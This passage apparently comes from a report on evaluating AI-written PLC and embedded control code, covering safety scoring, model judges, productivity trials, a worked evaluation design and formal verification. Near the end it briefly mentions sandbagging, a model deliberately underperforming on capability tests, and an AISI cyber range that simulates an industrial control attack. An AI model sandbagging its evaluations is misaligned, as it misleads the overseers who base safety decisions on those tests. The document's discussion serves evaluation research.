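The third choice is to fail only what every firm prohibits. In the same example, this raises the score to 80%. Shared prohibitions are the easiest rules to defend in public, and companies may be willing to discuss them because such rules reveal little about any one plant. But this standard is lenient, since each firm would reject 10 of the 80 outputs that pass.

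For a public benchmark, it seems best to apply shared safety prohibitions to every output and to give the model house rules in a document with the task. Evaluators should score compliance with the house rules separately. *PLCWorld* already separates safety from success. It accepts any program that meets the requirements, whatever its internal structure, and records safety violations even when the task succeeds. A single combined score would hide how often programs break safety rules. On the hardest motion tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 16% of cases, and its programs broke a safety rule in 65% of the cases that ran.

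### Model judges with expert rubrics

Because experts are expensive, many evaluators have a language model do the grading, often using a rubric, a list of criteria that experts have written. *PRBench* (2025) compared three model judges with pairs of experts on 101 professional reasoning tasks, where a grader decided whether a response met each criterion. OpenAI trained a grader for GDPval to compare pieces of work as its experts would. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 and human experts chose the better report in ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Five experts judged each pair, and each expert saw only one.

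| Test | Model judge and expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| *PRBench*, best judge (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| GDPval (agreement) | 66% | 71% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* (agreement) | 68% | 58% |

In two of the three tests, the judge agreed with experts at least as well as they agreed with each other. A judge can do this without being better than the experts, by always siding with the majority. If five experts split four to one on every pair of reports, such a judge would match 80% of the individual verdicts, while two experts chosen at random would agree only 60% of the time. Expert verdicts are also weak ground truth when experts agree only 58% of the time on a choice between two options.

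A model can grade poorly even with a good rubric. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded AI-written answers to a Polish legal examination, using the official criteria and the correct analysis. It gave higher marks than the human committee, barely distinguished good answers from poor ones and missed many of the legal faults the committee found. It judged style better. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o, but the pattern is a concern for PLC code, where a neat program can have a bad interlock.

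He and colleagues list other known biases. Model judges can favour an answer because of its position or length, and can overrate AI-written solutions compared with human ones. Evaluators can reduce position bias by showing each pair in both orders. To address the bias towards AI-written solutions, they can use a judge from a different developer, although models that learned from the same public code may still share a preference for that code.

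Comparing several model judges with one another can help eliminate erratic ones. But *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tested judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, acknowledges that this can't show whether any judge is correct. An expert has to grade a sample to check that, and even the expert may be wrong.

Model judges are most useful when they save experts time but leave safety verdicts to the experts. *Benchmarking and validation of prompting techniques for AI-assisted industrial PLC programming* uses models to check PLC code for correctness, readability, modularity and safety, and human experts to review anything safety-critical. Those experts should also review a random sample of the programs that the models passed.

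Evaluators can find out how much a judge depends on its rubric by giving it the faulty sensor driver twice, with and without a criterion about the cache. If the judge catches the fault only with the criterion, the rubric supplied knowledge the judge lacked, and the judge would probably also miss similar faults that no expert has yet described.

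## Reports and surveys from industrial use

Reports from industrial use can cover real tasks, norms and consequences that a benchmark leaves out. An engineer who accepts a program at work has to follow the company's own rules, and a mistake may stop a machine or lose the company a customer, while an expert who reviews a program for a benchmark knows that nobody will install it. However, these reports seldom compare the work with similar work done without AI, and they often come from the company that sells the tool.

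### The 45% time saving at KUKA and Midea

KUKA has built the SemaPLC agent into its engineering software, iiQWorks. Tu and colleagues report that PLC programming and debugging take about one person-month for a typical custom project. According to reports from several internal projects, the agent cut development time by 45% on average, or about nine working days for a project of that length.

Tu and colleagues don't give the number of projects or explain how the time was measured, and they describe no control group. The comparison could be with earlier projects, planned hours or an engineer's guess at how long the job would have taken. The size of the effect is also slightly unclear, because the abstract calls it a 45% improvement in efficiency. An engineer who needs 45% less time can do 82% more work in a day, but a 45% rise in output per hour would cut the time by only 31%.

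Selective reporting can make an agent appear to save a lot of time when it saves none. Suppose the agent made no difference, and actual project times varied around the plan with a standard deviation of 30%. If reports came only from the faster half of the projects, the average reported saving would be 24%. For the average to reach 45%, they would have to come from roughly the fastest sixth. There is no evidence that anyone selected KUKA's reports this way, but readers can't rule it out without knowing how many projects used the agent and how many of those were reported.

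Tu and colleagues also quote an engineer whose customer asked, the day before a holiday, for a complete set of PLC programs to commission on site afterwards. The engineer expected to work overtime but finished the code in one day with the agent. The task and deadline were real, but the engineer was speaking before commissioning ("We can now use the code on site after the holiday"), when a bad interlock would not yet have shown up.

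The internal deployment runs two open-weight DeepSeek models on the company's own servers to keep project code inside the company. Even with SemaPLC, both models had runtime scores below 60 on the plant tasks. The benchmark measures the agent alone, while the 45% saving comes from project reports that measure an engineer and an agent together. The saving could still be real, because an engineer can correct a faulty draft faster than they can write a program from scratch.

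### A trial with a control group

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has measured whether AI saves time using a proper comparison, though for ordinary software. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their public projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks from their projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

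Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after 246 tasks they believed it had cut it by 20%.

Those models are long out of date, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. The gap between belief and measurement is a more lasting concern, because it comes from how people judge their own time. If the KUKA figure relied on engineers' own estimates, and they overestimated by the same 39 points, the true saving would be about 6%. Nobody has checked whether control engineers misjudge their time by that much.

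Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. One was that the AI lacked undocumented knowledge of the project. A developer said the team kept a particular line of code because it knew of an odd backwards compatibility case, and that this was hard to convey to the model. Another said the AI behaved like a new contributor and made its edits in the wrong place. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, all of it public, so the model could have read the line but not the reason for keeping it.

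These are developers' comments, and the trial didn't vary how much project knowledge the model had, so we don't know how much of the 19% slowdown came from the model lacking that knowledge. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well, which is consistent with their knowing things the model didn't, but experts also have less to gain from any help on a familiar task.

In a similar example from control engineering, *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes connecting a model to a demonstration machine that sorts metal discs by colour. Kersting and Benndorf gave the model the list of input and output signals, the device labels and existing programs, but they still had to explain where the magazines of discs were, which sensor reading meant that a magazine was loaded, and which way the conveyor belt ran. A short explanation was enough,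 but this was one small machine, and they haven't yet published scores with and without the plant information.

### Later trials and newer models

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the following February that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero.

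METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. An automation company that ran such a trial today could have the same problem, since the engineers who rely most on an agent would be the least willing to work without it.

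Giving every participant the same task avoids this problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Even Opus 4.6 is much newer than the models in the 2025 trial.

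This pilot compares two models, so it doesn't measure the benefit of using AI over not using it. A fixed task also keeps participants from using the years of project knowledge they brought to the first trial, and in a closed domain that knowledge matters most. A company could keep some of it in the test by having engineers from one plant all program the same new section of that plant.

### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

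Saving time is worth less if the code isn't good enough to keep. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 patches written by five models for three public Python projects. Of these, 265 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, without being told which patches were written by humans and which by models.

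The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores.

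Maintainers rejected some patches over style or the project's conventions. They rejected others for breaking other code or not properly fixing the fault, which were real errors that the tests had missed. Without the human patches, readers might have blamed every rejection on the models, when part of the cause is that maintainers disagree about what is good enough.

The adjustment isn't perfect, because a maintainer who recognised an old human patch might have accepted it for that reason, which would make the models look worse by comparison. The models also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can respond to a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The result is therefore much stronger evidence of what a test score means than of what models can do.

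The gap could be wider at a pump maker, because these projects' code and past reviews are public and the pump maker's are not.

### What embedded engineers use models for

RunSafe Security surveyed more than 200 people in the US, the UK and Germany who work on embedded systems in critical infrastructure for its 2025 report *AI in Embedded Systems*. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* gives the main results. More than 80% of respondents use AI, and 83% have put AI-written code into production. The most common use was testing and validation (28%), followed by writing code (19%), while 10% named security scanning. Security was the main worry about AI-written code for 53% of respondents, while others mentioned debugging, maintainability and unclear regulation.

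In another survey, the polling company Censuswide questioned 785 developers and security staff in June 2025 for Black Duck (2025), which sells software security tools. Nearly nine in ten organisations used AI coding assistants, and more than one in five lacked confidence that they could prevent the security flaws these might introduce. A quarter of the organisations banned the assistants, but 75% of those admitted their developers used them anyway. That is about 19% of all the organisations, and this use is unlikely to appear in any project report.

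These surveys show that AI is common in embedded work, but they give little evidence of how well it performs. The 83% could include both a company that has put one AI-written test script into production and a company that lets a model write its brake controller. The headline figures also combine industries, so they don't show what avionics engineers do.

Interviews are better for finding out what engineers reject and why. Sun and Staron (2026), in *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, held group interviews with ten senior engineers from four companies in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery. The engineers used models to write unit tests and other test cases, and one said that a model became "much better" once it had access to the compiler. An engineer from the machinery company said that developers "cannot just take the code" and have to rewrite it. Sun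 and Staron explain that embedded products must behave predictably and that engineers need to trace how they were made, while a model can give different code for the same request. Sun and Staron invited people already working on AI projects, so the interviews probably missed engineers who had given up on the tools.

Some of these teams now write instruction files for their agents, covering what the code is for, its timing limits and the hardware it depends on. The files serve the same purpose as the skill files in IoT-SkillsBench. Writing them makes engineers record knowledge that they used to pass on in person, if at all. Evaluators would find them very useful, but a company has as much reason to protect these files as to protect its code.

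### How far to trust self-reports

Neither Help Net Security's article nor Black Duck's announcement gives a response rate. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. The sample included 87 software engineers and 129 academics and doctoral students, and was not specific to embedded work.

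The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. For example, someone may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may not matter much. METR staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

METR also examined more closely seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It found public results of the work for two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. In a closed domain, an outsider couldn't make even this check, because the results would be inside a product or a plant.

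### Field failures

Little is public about failures of AI-written code in these fields. A third of the organisations in RunSafe's survey reported a cyber incident involving embedded software in the past year, but RunSafe didn't attribute these incidents directly to AI. In the same survey, 96% of respondents were confident they could find vulnerabilities in AI-written code with their existing tools. Developers in METR's first trial were also confident about their own speed, but they were wrong.

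A failure could easily happen without anyone outside the company hearing about it. If the faulty sensor driver went into a pump, customers would notice an occasional wrong reading and might return the pump as defective. The maker could fix the driver in a routine update described as a stability improvement. Even the maker might not know that a model had written the code, especially if the company had banned AI assistants. The shortage of public cases is therefore weak evidence either that AI-written firmware is safe or that it is causing hidden harm.

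### What companies choose to publish

Secrecy tends to keep the most useful details out of published reports and surveys. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026) reports that 28% of the engineers surveyed use internal company tools, but the published data omit the free-text answers because they could identify people. Those answers are where an engineer would be most likely to explain why a tool failed.

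AI companies also withhold details of their own work. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a list of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers of the assessment at least know where the gaps are, unlike readers of KUKA's project reports.

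Commercial interest also affects what gets published. Respondents to a survey by RunSafe, which Automation Magazine describes as a maker of "cyberhardening" technology for embedded systems, rated protection of running software as highly important. They may well be right, but RunSafe had a commercial reason to ask. Siemens, Beckhoff and B&R all sell AI assistants for PLC programming, and Kersting and Benndorf point out that these products lack controlled evaluation datasets. They also cite ABB's estimate of the effort Spec2Control saves without mentioning that the estimate excludes checking time, which shows that a seller's figure can be repeated without its conditions.

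Companies can publish better evidence without giving away their products. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 96 Google engineers, in which AI significantly shortened the time they took on one complex task. AKE Technologies, which builds production and testing equipment, let Fares learn its development process from the inside for a case study on robot programs. Its developers often adapt code from an earlier production line, so the study could use a task from real work.

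Outside researchers can also combine data from many companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events from 718 firms, supplied by a company that sells engineering analytics. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the gain didn't fully carry over to finished software. When firms used agents, code review became the bottleneck, because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. The data supplier checked the paper for proprietary information but not for its scientific content.

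That result is another reason to be cautious about the 45% figure, which may not include the time a colleague spends checking the program. KUKA and Midea could address this without revealing any customer's code. They could publish the number of projects, the hours spent on programming, review and commissioning in each, and the faults found on site, along with the same figures for projects done without the agent.

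## A worked example of a valid evaluation

Suppose six engineering firms that program control systems for chemical plants want to know whether a model can write interlock logic that a control engineer would accept for factory testing. In a factory acceptance test, the customer watches the control system respond to simulated plant signals before the vendor ships it. The firms and their results are invented, but the methods and many of the figures behind them come from published work.

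### The claim and the decision

The firms want to decide whether the model should write first drafts for an engineer to check. They therefore test a narrow claim: given one section of a control narrative and the documents an engineer would have, this model, with these tools and this budget, writes interlock logic that an engineer would send to factory testing unchanged. The claim doesn't cover the separate safety system that shuts a plant down in an emergency.

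The pass rate they need depends on how long checking takes. Koziolek and colleagues estimate about 43 minutes to check a section and 86 to 128 minutes to draw it by hand. If drawing takes 107 minutes, a section takes 150 minutes without the model. With the model, an engineer spends 43 minutes checking the draft and, if it is no good, another 150 minutes starting again. If *p* is the share of drafts that engineers accept, the model saves time when

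43 + 150(1 − *p*) < 150, or *p* > 43/150 ≈ 29%.

If a model's draft takes twice as long to check as a colleague's, the threshold rises to 57%. The firms write down both thresholds before the first run and time the reviewers to find out which one applies. They separately require that the model's drafts contain no more dangerous errors than engineers' own drafts do.

### Tasks from project records

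The evaluators go through time sheets, change requests and the fault lists from past factory tests to see what engineers spent their time on and what went wrong. They might find these types of task:

- writing the interlocks for a new plant section from its narrative
- adding an interlock to existing logic without disturbing the rest
- deciding what the program does when a sensor fails
- writing a bypass that lets operators start the plant and then cancels itself
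- noticing that the narrative contradicts itself or leaves something out, and asking about it

Working from records makes it harder to skip tasks that are awkward to set up. Koziolek and colleagues, for example, didn't test merging new logic with existing logic, though they consider it crucial when a firm extends a plant. When a narrative has gaps, the evaluators prepare the missing details in advance and provide them only in response to a model's questions.

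The evaluators set the number of tasks of each type according to the hours engineers spent on that type of work, except for sensor failures. These take little of engineers' time but can be dangerous, so the evaluators include extra tasks on them and give each one less weight in the overall score.

Next, the evaluators draw three plants at random from each firm's list of finished projects, and 15 or 16 sections from each plant. That gives 276 tasks from 18 plants. There is plenty of material, since a mid-sized plant can take ten engineers more than a year to program. The evaluators draw the plants at random because firms might pick their tidiest ones. But these six firms volunteered, so the result may not hold for firms that refused.

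### Substitutes for confidential sections

An engineer at each firm rewrites the chosen sections as synthetic substitutes. The engineer changes the product, the equipment names and the limits, but keeps the number of conditions, their order of priority and any mistakes in the original narrative. If the engineer corrected the mistakes, the substitutes would be easier than real work, as ABB's synthetic narratives probably were.

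To test how faithful the substitutes are, the firms run the model on 60 of the originals inside their own systems and have their engineers judge both versions. Firms that prohibit cloud models can take part only if the model can run on their own servers. The results might be:

| | Passes the substitute | Fails the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the original | 29 | 4 |
| Fails the original | 7 | 20 |

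The model passes 36 substitutes and 33 originals, a difference of 5 percentage points. With only 60 pairs, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the substitutes could be as much as 16 points easier than the originals. Halving that margin would take about 240 pairs. The seven originals that the model failed after passing their substitutes are worth examining. If several depended on the same unwritten rule, the writers left that rule out of the substitutes and should add something like it.

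### What the model can read and use

The model gets what an engineer on the project would have, including the vendor's manuals, the function block library and the firm's house rules. The agent that Kersting and Benndorf built for PLC programming also reads the plant's list of input and output signals, its device labels, the configuration of its hardware modules and parts of existing programs. ABB had to interview engineers to learn how to combine its library blocks, so the evaluators write up similar advice before anyone sees the model's answers.

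Kersting and Benndorf give their agent one of four levels of access: chat, code, compile or deploy. In this evaluation, the model can compile its code and run it on a simulated controller. It can't send anything to plant equipment, because a wrong command could cause damage. The evaluators keep the reference programs, formal properties and fault scenarios in a separate workspace, as Tu and colleagues did.

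The tools have to stay the same throughout, because they affect how far apart the models score. On Tu and colleagues' standalone tasks, the best and worst of seven models were 38 points apart without SemaPLC's tools and guidance, and 15 points apart with them.

### A transmitter fault and a low flow

The refinery task that SemaPLC at first got wrong shows why the oracle needs several layers. The task requires a setpoint of 500 when the flow is low and 2,500 when the transmitter is faulty, and the fault takes priority when both happen at once. This matters because a flow transmitter with a broken wire often reads zero, so the program receives a fault and a low flow reading together.

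LLM4PLC and AutoPLC produced code that didn't compile. The code from Agents4PLC compiled, but it handled the two conditions one after the other, in roughly this way:

```
IF TransmitterFault THEN
    Setpoint := 2500.0;
END_IF;
IF LowFlow THEN
    Setpoint := 500.0;
END_IF;
```

A PLC runs these lines from top to bottom, so when both conditions hold, 500 overwrites 2,500. Replacing the second `IF` with an `ELSIF` in the same statement would fix this. Tu and colleagues found the mistake by reading the code and didn't measure it in a run. SemaPLC's first draft had a different mistake, using 2,500 for both causes. The setpoints would be:

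| Program | Low flow only | Fault only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| One value for both causes | **2,500** | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Fault value overwritten | 500 | 2,500 | **500** |

*Compilation* passes both faulty programs, because each is valid code.

*Formal properties* can catch both. For the overwritten value, the property should require the setpoint to be 2,500 whenever the transmitter is faulty at the end of a scan. A model checker would then report the case where the flow is also low. But the program would pass if someone had written the property's condition as "faulty and the flow is not low". Engineers often add a timer so that a brief glitch doesn't count as a fault, and the verifier that Tu and colleagues used reached no verdict on any program with a timer. The evaluators record such results as "no verdict" and leave the decision to the other layers.

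*Simulated faults* caught SemaPLC's mistake, but simulating a low flow alone would miss the overwritten value, which appears only when both conditions hold. A simulator can easily run all 256 combinations of eight on-off conditions, but it also has to vary the order in which the conditions occur.

*Hardware tests* can reveal timing that the simulator leaves out. Suppose an evaluator disconnects the transmitter from a real input card, and the card shows a low reading at once but reports the fault two scans later. Even the correct program would then output 500 for two scans before switching to 2,500. The test equipment must record every scan, because occasional samples could miss those two.

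*Expert review* covers what nobody wrote down. If the wire has a loose connection, the fault will come and go, and the setpoint will jump back and forth with it. An engineer might insist that the program hold 2,500 until an operator resets it, even if the narrative doesn't mention a reset.

This division of labour also keeps the automated checks fair, because they test only stated rules. Only the experts can reject a program for breaking an unstated rule. García-Carrasco and colleagues similarly kept their hidden tests consistent with the brief by deriving both from one control plan.

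Every layer has to test the same file. SemaPLC discards all earlier verdicts whenever the agent edits its program, since even a small edit can undo a result. The evaluators freeze each program when the model submits it, then report how many programs failed each layer after passing the earlier ones. Kim and colleagues use a similar measure, the "execution gap", which is the share of cases where the program passes an initial check of its format and signals but fails the task or breaks a safety rule.

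### Engineers' own work as a baseline

The evaluators also ask engineers to write 40 of the sections from the same documents, without AI. These programs go through every layer, and the reviewers see them mixed in with the model's, unlabeled and in the same format. The engineers' programs should be first drafts, because logic from a finished project has already had its mistakes corrected.

Suppose the reviewers accept 32 of the engineers' 40 programs. Then 80% is a more reasonable standard for the model than 100%. These programs also test the oracle. If the automated layers fail 10 of them and the reviewers accept 7 of those 10, the layers are probably too strict. The evaluators find out why, correct the tests and rescore every program. They do this before looking at the model's results, so that they can't adjust the tests in its favour.

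Reviewers don't need to read all 276 of the model's programs. Suppose the automated layers pass 180 and fail 96. Two reviewers read a random 60 of the passes and agree to accept 48, or 80%. They also read a random 30 of the failures and accept 3, or 10%. The estimated share of acceptable programs is then

(180 × 0.80 + 96 × 0.10) / 276 ≈ 56%.

This has the same purpose as correcting a score for the oracle's error rates, but the error rates come from this model's own programs. At about 43 minutes per program, two reviewers would need a combined total of roughly 185 hours to review these 90 programs and the engineers' 40. Reviewing every program would take about 450 hours.

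### Rotating the held-out tasks

The evaluators divide the tasks by plant, because two sections of one plant share a library and often a style. They use a few extra plants to set up the tools and advice, and keep the 18 test plants sealed until the run.

Each year they retire six of the 18 plants and add six new ones. To check whether the new tasks are harder, they run both the old and new tasks on an older model whose training ended before any of them were written. If a newer model does much better than expected on the old plants but not on the new ones, the old tasks have probably leaked. Tasks can leak even if nobody publishes them, because a cloud model's developer receives each task when the test runs, so the contract should prohibit the developer from keeping the tasks or training on them.

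### How many tasks and how many plants

Uncertainty is greatest at a pass rate of 50%. A 95% margin of 5 points either way then requires

*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

independent tasks. With 276 independent tasks, the margin would be about 6 points. But tasks from one plant aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a block in the plant's library may fail every task that uses it.

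The within-source correlation, *ρ*, measures how alike the results from one plant are. With an average of *m* tasks per plant, the sample loses value by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* = 1 + (15.3 − 1) × 0.1 ≈ 2.43.

If the correlation is 0.1, the 276 tasks provide only as much information as 276 / 2.43 ≈ 113 independent tasks, and the margin grows to about 9 points. The commercial part of SWE-Bench Pro also has 276 tasks from 18 sources, so its margin of about 6 points would be too small if its tasks were similarly correlated.

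More tasks from the same plants help much less than more plants:

| Plants | Tasks per plant | Total tasks | Effective sample | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | about 15 | 276 | 113 | ±9.2 |
| 18 | 100 | 1,800 | 165 | ±7.6 |
| 46 | 6 | 276 | 184 | ±7.2 |
| 92 | 3 | 276 | 230 | ±6.5 |
| 108 | 5 | 540 | 386 | ±5.0 |

With 18 plants, the effective sample can never exceed 18 / 0.1 = 180, however many tasks the evaluators write.

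The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. At 0.05 the margin would be about 8 points, and at 0.2 about 12. A small pilot may not give a good enough estimate of the correlation. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations of trials that randomise whole groups of people, in which pilots were usually too small to give one.

After the run, the evaluators can calculate the margin from the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how similar the results from each plant are. If all the tasks from a plant have the same result, the plant counts as one observation, and if the results are unrelated, each task counts separately. The Python library *evalci* (2026) offers another method, which repeatedly resamples whole clusters and measures how much the score changes. Both methods tend to understate the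 uncertainty when there are few clusters. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that allowed for the clusters gave reliable intervals at every sample size. With 18 plants from only six firms, the evaluators should use such a model or a small-sample correction.

Having experts read only 90 of the programs adds uncertainty. The estimate of 56% would have a margin of roughly 11 points, giving a range of 45% to 67%. If checking a model's draft takes no longer than checking a colleague's, the threshold is 29%, and the whole range is well above it, so the drafts save time. If checking takes twice as long, the threshold is 57%, which falls inside the range, and the firms need more plants and more reviews to decide.

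### Proofs instead of expert verdicts

Each new model the firms test produces another 276 programs to judge. Machine-checked proofs could reduce this work. Someone specifies exactly what a program must do, a model writes the program and a proof that it meets that specification, and a small, trusted piece of software checks the proof. Nobody has to vote on each program, and the proof covers every input in the specification rather than only those someone tested.

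Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with huge numbers of generated inputs, so each already had small test programs. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, the researchers turned the expected outcome of each test into a formal statement that, for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude proved this for 239 test programs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks, whereas proofs of this kind used to take experts years.

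Claude also found and patched bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that one was a buffer overflow in libexpat, and gives the length of the proofs as about 180 million lines. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives it as a billion. Nobody could read that much, or needs to, because Rocq checks every step.

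The proofs apply to single-threaded programs on a modelled RISC-V processor running a modelled version of Linux. They also don't address the kind of mistake in the refinery task. The program with the overwritten setpoint never crashes, so it would satisfy the same statement. It has a logic bug, meaning it breaks a rule about how the software should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

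Proofs can also show that a program gives the right output. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the format's public standard. That standard already defined the right output, but for a chemical plant, an engineer has to turn a prose narrative into formal statements, any of which can be wrong.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. A researcher made the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45. A model translated the claim into formal language but made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition never holds and the false claim becomes provable. A plant specification could fail in the same way. Suppose it requires a setpoint of 2,500 whenever the transmitter is faulty and its reading is valid, but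 defines a valid reading as one from a transmitter without a fault. Every program satisfies that requirement, including the one with the overwritten setpoint.

Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in stressing how hard specifications are, but they also cite research. In one study, an agent got 89.5% of its formal statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics. In another, model judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications written by models.

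So experts still have to judge the specification, but only once per task, however many models the firms test. This can take longer than the proofs. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the main human bottleneck was preparing the definitions and theorem statements for people to check, and most of the time went into making Claude's definitions readable. A control engineer might find a table of conditions and setpoints, like the one for the refinery task, easier to check than a page of logic.

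The evaluators can also test a specification on programs with known verdicts. It should reject both faulty refinery programs and accept the corrected one. The hardware tests are still necessary, because a proof assumes that the real input card behaves like the modeled one. If the modeled card reports the fault immediately, a proof can't reveal the two scans at 500.

### What to publish when the tasks are secret

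The firms can't publish the original sections, and publishing the current substitutes would spoil them for future tests. They can still publish enough for outsiders to judge the result:

- the claim, the two thresholds and the scoring plan, dated before the first run
- the number of firms and plants the evaluators approached, and how many refused
- the number of tasks of each type and the share of engineers' hours that type represents
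- the model version, tools, budget and kinds of document supplied
- the results at each layer, including "no verdict", with the estimated correlation within plants
- the reviewers' agreement, the acceptance rate for engineers' own programs and the comparison of originals with substitutes
- who paid for the evaluation, and who could stop its publication

Keles notes that people mean many things by "formally verified", so any proofs should come with the statements they prove. A firm can remove confidential values and still publish the rule that a transmitter fault overrides a low flow.

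After each firm has checked the retired substitutes, the evaluators should publish them in full, with their tests and the reviewers' reasons. To show that nobody has altered these tasks, they can publish a cryptographic hash of each task in the sealed set before the run. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. When the evaluators release the tasks, anyone can compute their hashes and compare them with the published ones.

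Failures are also worth publishing. Anthropic is releasing the specifications for programs it could not prove, along with proofs for programs that needed no code changes. The firms could similarly release retired tasks on which the automated layers and the experts disagreed, so that outsiders can see where the oracle is weakest.

An independent control engineer could check a sample of the tasks that stay secret, as Scale could arrange for SWE-Bench Pro's commercial tasks. Each firm may remove details that identify a plant, but it shouldn't be able to remove a bad result. If a deletion affects a conclusion, the evaluators should say so.

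## What capability and safety claims can rest on

The six firms in the worked example tested whether a model's drafts would save their engineers time. A security agency might want to know whether the model could help someone sabotage a chemical plant, and a safety assessor might want to know whether a program the model wrote is fit to run there. These questions need different evidence, even though a benchmark score can seem to answer them all.

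### Expert work, dangerous work and safe output

To claim that a model can do expert work, evaluators need to show that it succeeds on tasks that represent the work and that experts would accept the results.

A claim that a model can't do something dangerous rests on the model's failures in tests. Those failures support the claim only if the evaluators gave the model a real chance to succeed.

A claim that *a model's output is safe to use* is about one particular program. A model might write 99 good drivers and then the faulty sensor driver, so the assessor has to judge the driver that will go into the pump.

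Many of the oracle defects that auditors found push scores down, which weakens a developer's claim that its model is skilled but makes a claim that its model is harmless look stronger. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI uses evaluation results in its deployment decisions, and after auditing SWE-Bench Pro it warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

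### Why a low score is weak evidence of inability

A model that scores 20% on a public set of control tasks might still be able to help an attacker interfere with a plant. The public tasks may leave most of the field unmeasured, as the coverage bounds showed. The model may also have been tested without help that an attacker could supply. For example, expert skill files greatly improved one model's firmware results without any change to the model.

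An attacker could have manuals, software tools, stolen drawings or help from a former employee of the plant. To support a claim that a model lacks a capability, evaluators therefore have to give it at least as much help as a plausible attacker could get. This standard differs from the one in the worked example, where the model got what an honest engineer would have.

The number of attempts matters too, because an attacker may need only one success. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. If evaluators see no success in ten independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is

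1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

Evaluators would need to see a model fail a task about 300 times in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 1%. Even then, the model might have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

### An industrial control test that models failed, then passed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks without human help. It uses cyber ranges, which it describes as expert-built simulated networks with weaknesses arranged in a chain. One range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

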